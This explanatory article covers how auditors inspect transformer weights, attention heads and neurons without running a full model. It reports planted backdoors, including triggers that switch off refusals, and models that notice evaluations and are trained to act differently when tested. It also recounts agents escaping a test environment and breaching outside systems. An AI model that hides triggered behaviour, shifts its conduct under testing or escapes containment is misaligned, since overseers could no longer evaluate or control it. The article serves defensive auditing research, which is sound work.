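# Auditing parts of a neural network without running the whole model

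## What it means to inspect part of a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by a programmer. Auditors check networks for faults and dangers, usually by giving the network inputs and judging its outputs. They can also study a single component (a weight matrix, a neuron, or a group of neurons that together do one job) without running the whole model. Most of the methods for this come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

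Auditors look for dangerous capabilities and harmful dispositions. A dangerous capability is an ability to do serious harm, such as writing working malware, whether or not the model tends to use it. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering or deceiving users. Some capabilities and dispositions may be detectable from the weights, but others may appear only when the whole system runs.

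### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a form suited to reading weights. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. The layers alternate between attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An output layer, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

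Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, control where the head reads from. The head multiplies the current position's vector by W_Q and the vectors at the available positions by W_K, and the dot products between the results determine how much weight it gives each source position. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, control what information the head moves. W_V extracts information from the source vector, and W_O writes it into the residual stream at the destination.

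An attention head's four matrices act only in two products, W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V, so an auditor can multiply the stored matrices and study what the head would attend to and what it would copy without passing any text through the model. Layers affect one another only by adding to a shared stream, so multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in full for transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 of each.

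MLP layers are harder to inspect. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero) and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Because of the non-linear step, multiplying matrices doesn't fully describe what the layer does. The neurons also have to share the stream's limited number of dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model there have been a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions. Networks get around this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as the text being in French. One result of superposition is the polysemantic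 neuron, which responds to several unrelated things.

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think performs one task. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the full model computes.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and backdoors

Many of the models an auditor examines were made by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. The existing model is called the base model, and the model under audit is called the suspect. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. An auditor who has both the suspect and the base can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference.

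Sometimes the difference is already stored separately, as in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a small set of changes to add to a base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full set of changes would take about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter instead stores two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the change. Together they contain 65,536 numbers and confine the change to eight directions, so there is much less to search.

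A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) planted one in a small language model, which then wrote gibberish whenever its input contained the word SUDO in angle brackets. More worrying triggers switch off a model's refusals, so that anyone who knows the phrase can get help with requests the model would otherwise refuse.

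### Six levels of access

The levels below run from the least contact with a working model to the most.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Names, shapes and number formats of the matrices; settings; any code in the package | Is this the architecture the supplier described? Does the file contain anything besides weights? |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | Does any matrix look unlike those of ordinary models? What would this head copy? |
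| Weights plus base model | The weight difference | What did fine-tuning change, and in which layers? |
| One component on chosen inputs | Values entering and leaving a layer, head or neuron | What does this neuron respond to? |
| Extracted circuit | Several connected components without the rest | Are these parts enough to do the task? |
| Full execution | The complete model, its outputs and its actions | What does the model do on these inputs? |

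The first three levels are static inspection, in which no input passes through the suspect network. The next two are partial execution. The boundaries are not entirely sharp. To give a middle layer realistic inputs, an auditor must either run all the layers beneath it or make up vectors, which may not resemble anything the layer receives in use. Measuring a circuit's faithfulness also requires running the full model at least a few times for comparison.

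Policy papers use a coarser scale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (send queries, read outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as token probabilities and neuron activations) and white-box access (all internals, plus the right to retrain the model on an objective the evaluator chooses). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines its three regimes by the artefacts an investigator can obtain, and groups weights, training data and training configuration under white-box. Both scales measure how much access a developer grants, and neither distinguishes an auditor who reads the weights from one who runs the model.

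Deeper access helps some audits more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the target model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to hidden layers was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's answer to a different input. In tests on four large language models, the crucial step for telling lies from honest replies was gaining access to one hidden layer. All of these auditors read activations from models that someone had run in full, so the results apply to the lower half of the table and provide little evidence about audits that use weights alone.

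Goyal and colleagues scored the last two tasks by AUC (area under the curve), the usual score for detectors of bad models. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad model above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

### Reasons for stopping short of full execution

A suspect model may be unsafe to run. Goyal and colleagues describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved. Goworek and colleagues cite such escapes as a reason to audit models without running them. This argument is strongest for agents with tools and a network connection. A model that can only return text on an isolated machine is much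 less dangerous, and a single layer cannot take any action.

Models can also detect tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well language models distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Four open models reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.81, and on some benchmarks three frontier models gave an average probability above 0.83 that a transcript came from an evaluation. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned the testing so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

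It is less clear whether noticing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often a model took covert actions. In another experiment it cites, on open-weight reasoning models, a similar edit had at most small effects. Models can at least be trained to behave this way, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to act differently when it recognised a test. Static inspection avoids this problem because a model that is not running cannot react to being tested.

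Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that this severely weakens methods based on activations, because those methods need examples of what they are meant to find. They cite a benchmark in which a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, had to detect concepts. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when positive examples went from half the data to 1%. In their own case study, on a model with a planted trigger, a standard statistical method separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones when it had 313 triggered prompts to learn from, but failed when it had ten. An auditor who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to learn from. The weights, however, are the product of all the training data, including the poisoned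 examples.

The last reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model follows a hidden rule on exactly one of 2^40 possible inputs, which is about 1.1 trillion, and a tester draws inputs at random, each equally likely. One draw misses the rule with probability 1 − 2^−40. A million independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − 2^−40)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1,000,000 / 2^40 ≈ 0.99999909.

So the tester has less than one chance in a million of ever seeing the rule apply. A 50% chance would require about 762 billion draws, which would take 24 years at a thousand draws per second. 2^40 is a realistic number, since a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens gives 2^51 different three-token strings.

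The calculation assumes blind guessing. Real testers do better because they try likely phrases and follow hints from the model's internals. But in another respect, the assumption overstates what testing shows. The rate at which random inputs hit a trigger doesn't predict the rate in an attack, because whoever planted the trigger can send it every time.

Rare behaviour that nobody planted raises a similar problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million response may still occur thousands of times a day in a heavily used service, but that estimating the probability of even a one-in-100,000 event by plain sampling takes around a million samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that for much rarer events the count is nearly always zero, which doesn't show whether the true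 probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

In principle, the weights offer a way around this. In a 2026 contest run by the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, with the platform AIcrowd, entrants had to predict a network's average neuron activations from its weights, more accurately than by running it on samples with a similar amount of compute. Such methods are already more accurate than sampling on very wide networks, but they break down as the networks get deeper. The contest also used networks with random weights. The eventual goal is to handle trained networks, which the organisers call "remarkably hard".

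### Holding the weights and understanding them

A model's weights and architecture determine its output scores for every input, but different weights can produce the same outputs. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with their outgoing connections does not change what the network computes. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such orderings. A weight's position in a matrix therefore means nothing by itself, and two separately trained models can differ in nearly every weight while doing the same thing. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's ordering, so subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's makes sense, while subtracting an unrelated model's weights generally does not.

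An auditor who has the function may still be unable to read it. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Chelsea Voss and colleagues compared reading a network's weights to reverse-engineering a large compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions. Olah extended the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The architecture corresponds to the processor that executes the program, activations to the contents of memory, and neurons (or directions in a layer) to variables. The comparison appeals to auditors because engineers can understand an operating system by reading its code, which is finite, without trying every input. A network's parameters are also finite, and Olah writes that they describe the network completely "if we can somehow understand them".

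The comparison between networks and programs fails in several ways. Programs mostly keep one thing in each memory location, whereas a polysemantic neuron mixes several, so the reader cannot even list the variables. Networks also have a long tail of small weights. *Visualizing Weights* concentrates on the largest ones and notes that nobody knows how much the rest matter. Non-linear steps can hide a connection completely. In the image classifier that Voss and colleagues studied, certain neurons respond to a border between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. If the weights are multiplied through two layers without the non-linear step, the excitation from one case cancels the inhibition from the other, and the product shows no connection where there is a strong one.

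A compiled program also began as source code that somebody designed, and Goworek and colleagues show how much this matters. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Two language models then translated the weights back into Python. They were told not to run the network, and the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network was a program from the start. It used about 4% of its 20,486 weights, and those it used had a median size of 10. A network that learned Breakout by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. All the exact translations that Goworek and colleagues report are of networks written by language models.

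Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to understand even when every weight is visible. One model has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. From the weights, the researchers worked out that one neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and that a second holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. They explained five of the sixteen neurons in this way, but not the other eleven, most of which have dense connections. The largest model the group considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The group's standard is strict, since an explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by deduction from the weights. An auditor looking for one backdoor could settle for much less.

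Automating the reading of weights runs into the same difficulty. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict another network's output from its weights. On a full MLP block, it stalled at 45% because it had learned to copy the block's input and ignore the matrices. The paper attributes this to difficulty chaining the steps together, since the model had access to all the weights.

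### Three questions for an audit

Asking whether an audit found anything combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether anything is anomalous. Contests run by TrojAI, a US government research programme, and others test this directly. Teams sort clean models from backdoored ones, and their success is measured by AUC. Even when a detector scores well, most of the models it flags can be clean if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. It will flag about 51 models in every thousand, and on average fewer than one of them will have a backdoor. A clean result also has limits, some of them mathematically proven.

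Identifying an anomaly is harder than detecting it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and said that one was poisoned. When that model had been poisoned throughout training, Astra picked it correctly in all ten runs. It based its choice on a few rarely used tokens whose embeddings had been trained in one model but not in the other, and it took those tokens for the trigger. The embeddings had probably been changed by the gibberish in the poisoned training data, which drew on the entire vocabulary. Astra never found the real trigger or the behaviour it set off.

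Whether an anomaly would matter in use depends not only on the model but also on what people send it, which tools it can reach and what safeguards surround it. Zhong and Raghunathan read the weight differences of several popular models and found signs of training on emoji and on prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. They had correctly identified real changes, but no one needs to act on them. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether an anomaly would matter in use, and will usually have to run the model to find out. Someone with 3,000 uploaded fine-tunes and time to examine twenty can start by checking which ones contain anomalies.

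## Case studies that read attention heads and neurons from their weights

Multiplying an attention head's matrices by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables that a person can read, with a token labeling each row and column. Elhage and colleagues set out this method, and other researchers have since applied it to larger models and to MLP neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still describes heads this way.

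### Turning a head's matrices into tables of tokens

Take a model with a single attention layer, and ignore token positions and normalisation for now. Write each token as a vector t with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E converts t into W_E t, which is the vector the head receives. At the current position, which holds the destination token t_d, the head computes the query W_Q W_E t_d. At another position, which holds the source token t_s, it computes the key W_K W_E t_s. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

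score = t_dᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_s

The matrix in brackets is the query-key matrix in vocabulary terms, with one row and one column for every token. Each entry is the head's score when the row's token is the destination and the column's token is the source. The softmax function then turns the scores for all available positions into fractions that add up to 1.

The output-value matrix comes from following the source token the rest of the way. The head multiplies W_E t_s by W_V and then by W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix W_U converts that into scores for the next token. If the head gives all its attention to t_s, it changes the output scores by

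(W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_s

Each column of this matrix corresponds to one source token and lists how much attending to that token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. A head that puts 30% of its attention on a source token adds 30% of that token's column to the logits.

Together, the two matrices describe three-token patterns. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, the tokens "in" and "at" both attend back to "keep", which raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the output-value matrix does not depend on the destination token, so the same head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. An auditor can see this small fault in the weights without running the model on a test sentence.

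Reading the tables in full is impractical because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries. Individual entries can also mislead. A head's entry may be zero where another head already does the same job, and query-key entries for different destination tokens can't be compared directly, because softmax normalizes the scores for each destination separately.

Auditors read products such as W_Qᵀ W_K because the separate matrices are not unique. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that multiplying W_K by any invertible matrix M and W_Q by the inverse of M's transpose changes both matrices but leaves W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged. Two heads can therefore attend identically even if their stored matrices are quite different.

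### A score for copying

Since nobody can read billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would pick out one common behaviour, copying. A copying head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. Their measure uses eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. For an output-value matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mix of tokens raises its own scores, and a negative one means that the mix lowers them. The copying score is

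Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

and runs from −1 to +1.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the embedding and unembedding are both identity matrices, so the output-value matrix in vocabulary terms is just W_O W_V. If that matrix is diag(2, 1, 1), attending to any token raises that token's logit and no other. The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 1, so the score is 4/4 = +1. If the matrix is diag(−2, 1, −1), the head copies the second token and suppresses the other two, and the score is (−2 + 1 − 1)/(2 + 1 + 1) = −0.5.

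The score divides the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. Trained heads often have complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations and pull the score towards zero. These eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the absolute values in the denominator. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a pair at about 2.3 ± 1.6i in a small model, which adds 4.6 to the numerator and 5.6 to the denominator. The paper calls the score the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is a little misleading because the score can be negative. One of the paper's heads scores −0.65 on its query-key matrix.

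The calculation takes little compute because a head in these models has 64 internal dimensions, and reversing the order of multiplication gives a 64 by 64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 50,000 by 50,000 one. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had clearly positive scores, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they read the largest entries by hand.

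Even a high score does not prove that a head copies. For example, with two tokens, an output-value matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it scores a perfect +1. Yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe the score as evidence of copying on average. They also found copying harder to define than it first seems, because some heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense, which helps with pronouns and verbs but does not repeat any particular word.

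*ReDeEP* (2024) uses an estimate that takes less compute, based on the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it gives the numerator of the copying score but not the denominator. A matrix can have a positive trace even when most of its eigenvalues are negative. For example, diag(5, −1, −1) has a trace of 3, but two of its three eigenvalues are negative. *ReDeEP* adds a correction based on a theorem that bounds where eigenvalues can lie.

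The score can also identify negative copying. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used it to find this in the second layer of a model trained on number sequences, where the heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. A head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, does something comparable with words, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) checked the reading of its weights against its behaviour. According to the output-value matrix, for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens suppressed most. In cases from web text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24% of the time. The weights predicted the effect well, but the comparison used only cases of strong attention, so it didn't test whether the weights show when the head will attend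 strongly.

### Sorting heads by their query-key weights

The query-key matrix has summary numbers of its own. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) sorts heads into retrieval heads, which need the whole context, and streaming heads, which can manage with a small part of it, mostly recent tokens. The aim is to save computing power at long context lengths, and the algorithm needs no text. It computes the singular values of each head's query-key matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along its separate directions. It divides each by their total to get shares p_k, and then calculates the effective rank:

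effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4, while a matrix with one dominant singular value has an effective rank close to 1. In each layer, the algorithm labels the k heads with the lowest effective ranks as retrieval heads and the rest as streaming heads.

Because k is fixed, every layer has the same number of heads labeled as retrieval heads, whether or not that many do any retrieval. This is reasonable for allocating memory, but an auditor could not conclude from the label that a particular head does retrieval.

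### Projecting all the weights into the vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues' models had no MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in an ordinary transformer. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed reading all of a model's main weight matrices as lists of tokens. An MLP neuron's input vector (its weights on the residual stream) and output vector (what it adds back) each have as many entries as a token's embedding. The dot product of either vector with a token's embedding gives that token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough label for the neuron.

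The justification is an identity. If E is the embedding matrix and E′ is a matrix with EE′ = I, then for any residual-stream vector h and neuron input vector k,

hᵀk = (hᵀE)(E′k)

The right-hand side expresses the interaction between h and k through token scores. Strictly, the auditor should then read E′k. But when Dar and colleagues used the standard pseudo-inverse for E′, the top few tokens represented the vector poorly, so they used the transpose of E instead. This makes the projection an approximation, and the evidence that it is useful comes more from experiments than from the algebra.

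Their results were encouraging, but the examples were selected. From the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, they chose a few by hand whose top token pairs concerned word fragments, gender or geography. For the MLP layers, they showed neurons whose input and output vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, as about 5% of neurons did. They also ran the model on 60 film reviews. The top tokens of the most active weights overlapped more with those of the residual stream at the same point than with those of a randomly chosen residual stream vector, which suggests that the projections have some connection to what the model computes.

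After fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify film reviews, Dar and colleagues projected the change in its weights onto the vocabulary and found words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The pattern appeared in the weights that read from the residual stream but not in those that write to it. Dar and colleagues do not explain why.

### Naming what a head does

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used vocabulary projection to survey attention heads systematically. Their method, MAPS, starts with a list of token pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. For each head, it looks up the source token in the output-value matrix and checks whether the target is among the k tokens the head promotes most. The head's score for the relation is the share of pairs that pass. For example, if the right capital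 was in the top ten for 12 of 40 countries, the head would score 30%. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored above 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

They applied this to 20 relations and six models, the largest being Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. To check the scores, they gave each model short prompts such as "This is a document about England", recorded every head's output at the last token, and calculated the same share from those outputs. The table below gives the correlation between the two scores for Llama-3.1 8B, with the head forced to attend only to the word in question in the middle column and attending normally in the right-hand column.

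| Relation | Attending only to the word | Attending normally |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| English to French | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Company to product | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

For most relations, the weights are a good guide to which heads will perform them. The relations were also causally relevant. Removing the heads that MAPS identified for capitals cut Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Most of the estimates also held for names that span several tokens. But a correlation across a whole model doesn't give an error rate for any single head, so an auditor who finds a head scoring 20% on a relation can't tell from that score how likely the head is to actually perform it.

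MAPS found every head that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified as moving names or capitals. It also found 25 more heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one that perform similar operations, which studies of particular tasks had missed. Reading weights has an advantage here because a head that does nothing on the chosen test prompts still has an output-value matrix to examine.

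Elhelo and Geva's method starts from the head, so an auditor doesn't need to know what to look for. They ranked tokens by how much the head's matrix stretches or shrinks their embeddings, took the top 30, and listed the five tokens each one maps to most strongly. They then asked GPT-4o to describe a pattern in the lists or report that there was none. Across 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, it described a pattern in 62%. The patterns included capitalising words, completing fragments ("inhib" to "inhibition") and moving to a longer unit of time (day to month, month to year). In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases. The check compared the descriptions with the token lists, so it shows that GPT-4o can read the lists, but it doesn't show how the heads behave on ordinary text.

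The auditor's access determines which half of an attention head is easier to read. Anyone who can run the model can plot where a head attends. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) therefore treats the output-value half as the opaque one, since nothing makes its numbers correspond to things a person could name. With only the weights, the difficulty is nearly reversed. MAPS reads the output-value matrix and leaves out the query-key matrix, so it describes what a head would write but not when the head would attend.

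### Splitting a neuron into channels

Projecting a whole neuron into the vocabulary works badly when the neuron is polysemantic, because several lists of words are mixed together. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, developed a method called ROTATE to separate them. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from all the others. The version they use is

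Kurt(z) = E[((z − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

where μ is the mean of the values and σ their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If a vector gives one token out of 1,000 a score of 1 and the rest 0, its kurtosis is about 995; if it gives half of them 1 and half 0, its kurtosis is −2.

Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that kurtosis is a sensible guide. In two open models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, earlier research had found neurons that each promote a single clear concept. The median neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis was also near zero in an untrained model and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

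ROTATE takes one weight vector w from a neuron and searches for nearby vectors with high kurtosis, which the paper calls vocabulary channels.

1. Choose a random vector h and form the matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², which reflects vectors without changing their length.
2. Apply R to w to get a candidate v, and multiply v by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
3. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v), where z is the list of token scores. The kurtosis term favours vectors that act on few tokens. The cosine term keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them.
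4. Save v as a channel. Mask the tokens whose scores lie furthest from the mean, so that the next search cannot find the same channel again.
5. Repeat from a new random h, 50 times in all.

Without masking, the searches kept finding the same channel, so in a test with 20 repetitions the channels together accounted for only 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% with masking. When the researchers ran the whole procedure from different random starts, they recovered nearly the same set of channels each time.

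The main tests used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Google's small Gemma-2-2B-it model and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test faithfulness, the researchers had a language model read a channel's description and write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. They ran both sets through the model containing the neuron, and the channel passed if the first set produced significantly higher activations. To test completeness, they took text that strongly activated the neuron and asked another language model to pick the matching channel's description out of five, four of which came from other neurons. The baselines used features from sparse autoencoders, which learn from large amounts of activation data.

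| Test | Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Better autoencoder baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| | Chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Better autoencoder baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

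ROTATE beat the autoencoders in every layer, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. Plain vocabulary projection did far worse. When the researchers took a neuron's top 50 tokens as a channel, masked them and repeated the process, faithfulness was 0.10 and completeness 4%, both below chance. That comparison used only 20 neurons, but it's a reason not to trust the top tokens of a raw neuron.

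In a sample of Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues present this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens a direct projection would never reveal. But randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle of the list, so the ranks alone don't rule out that the channels are artifacts of the search. Better evidence comes from deleting channels from a neuron's input weights. Deleting a channel almost eliminated the neuron's response to text matching that channel, while deleting a different channel left the response nearly unchanged.

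The researchers also merged each neuron's channels into a single description and compared it with descriptions based on the text that activates the neuron most. On moderately activating text, a language model judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions to the strongest baseline's in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the most strongly activating examples, ROTATE nearly tied with a baseline that combined activating text with vocabulary projection.

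ROTATE finds its channels without running the model, but its evaluation relied on running it. A language model described each channel using the channel's top 50 tokens and passages that activated it, taken from a collection of two million tokens. An auditor who could not run the audited model would have to label the channels from the token lists alone, and the published scores don't measure how well that would work.

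### Where the readings weaken

All of these methods are most reliable in the first layer, where a head receives only token embeddings. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, a head in the second layer receives the embedding plus the outputs of 12 earlier heads. Its query and key therefore have 13 parts each, and its attention score, which multiplies the two, is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. In the third layer, the query and key have 169 parts each, and the score has 28,561 terms. Most of the terms also depend on where the earlier heads attended, which varies with the text.

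If "Anna Lee" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Lee" a more likely prediction when "Anna" comes up again. It relies on a first-layer head that copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding "Lee" also records "Anna". The induction head matches the current token against those records. Reading its query-key matrix on raw embeddings would miss this match, which appears only after multiplying in the earlier head's output-value matrix. When Elhage and colleagues did that for a two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalue scores, as the explanation predicted. However, a programming error hid some of the connections in their original diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

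*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) searches for such connections in bigger models by comparing the directions that different heads read from and write to. It identifies a hub head in GPT-2 small. The method shows which heads are related but not what they do. The paper covers only models with under a billion parameters, and it says the method may not carry over directly to newer attention designs.

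Some researchers correct for depth by replacing the raw embedding with something closer to what a later head receives. *Copy Suppression* passed every token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by the head's matrices. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) used the residual stream after the first MLP layer, taken from runs on actual prompts. Both corrections require running part of the model, so neither is purely static inspection. They also stop at the first layer, while the head in *Copy Suppression* is in the eleventh.

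As depth increases, it becomes harder to tell from the weights what a component receives but, up to a point, easier to tell what it writes. Elhelo and Geva's pipeline found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the earliest and last ones. ROTATE's faithfulness in Llama was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8 and 0.71 in layer 18. A likely reason is that later layers write in a form close to the output vocabulary, while early layers compute general features for other layers to use.

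Normalisation causes a different problem. Before each layer reads from the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. An auditor can fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor depends on the vector itself. Dar and colleagues ignored the factor because it changes a vector's size and not its direction. That is reasonable for finding which tokens a head promotes, but less safe for judging how much the head matters, which depends on the size of its contribution relative to those of all the other components.

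Token position also complicates the query-key matrix. Rotary position embeddings, a common design, rotate the query and key relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K then describes only distance zero, and every other distance has its own matrix. A head that seems to match identical tokens at distance zero might do something else at distance fifty.

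Some components have several purposes. Of the heads that MAPS classified, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B performed relations from more than one of its four categories, such as translation and factual knowledge. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in Gemma that takes positive values on code and mathematics involving minus signs, where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". On phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", it takes negative values and promotes "until", "wait" and "wasn't". A single list of top tokens would show only one of these two roles. The head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weights into simpler parts, found that most query and key parts had some weight in every head, though it treats this as weak evidence that the computations are shared.

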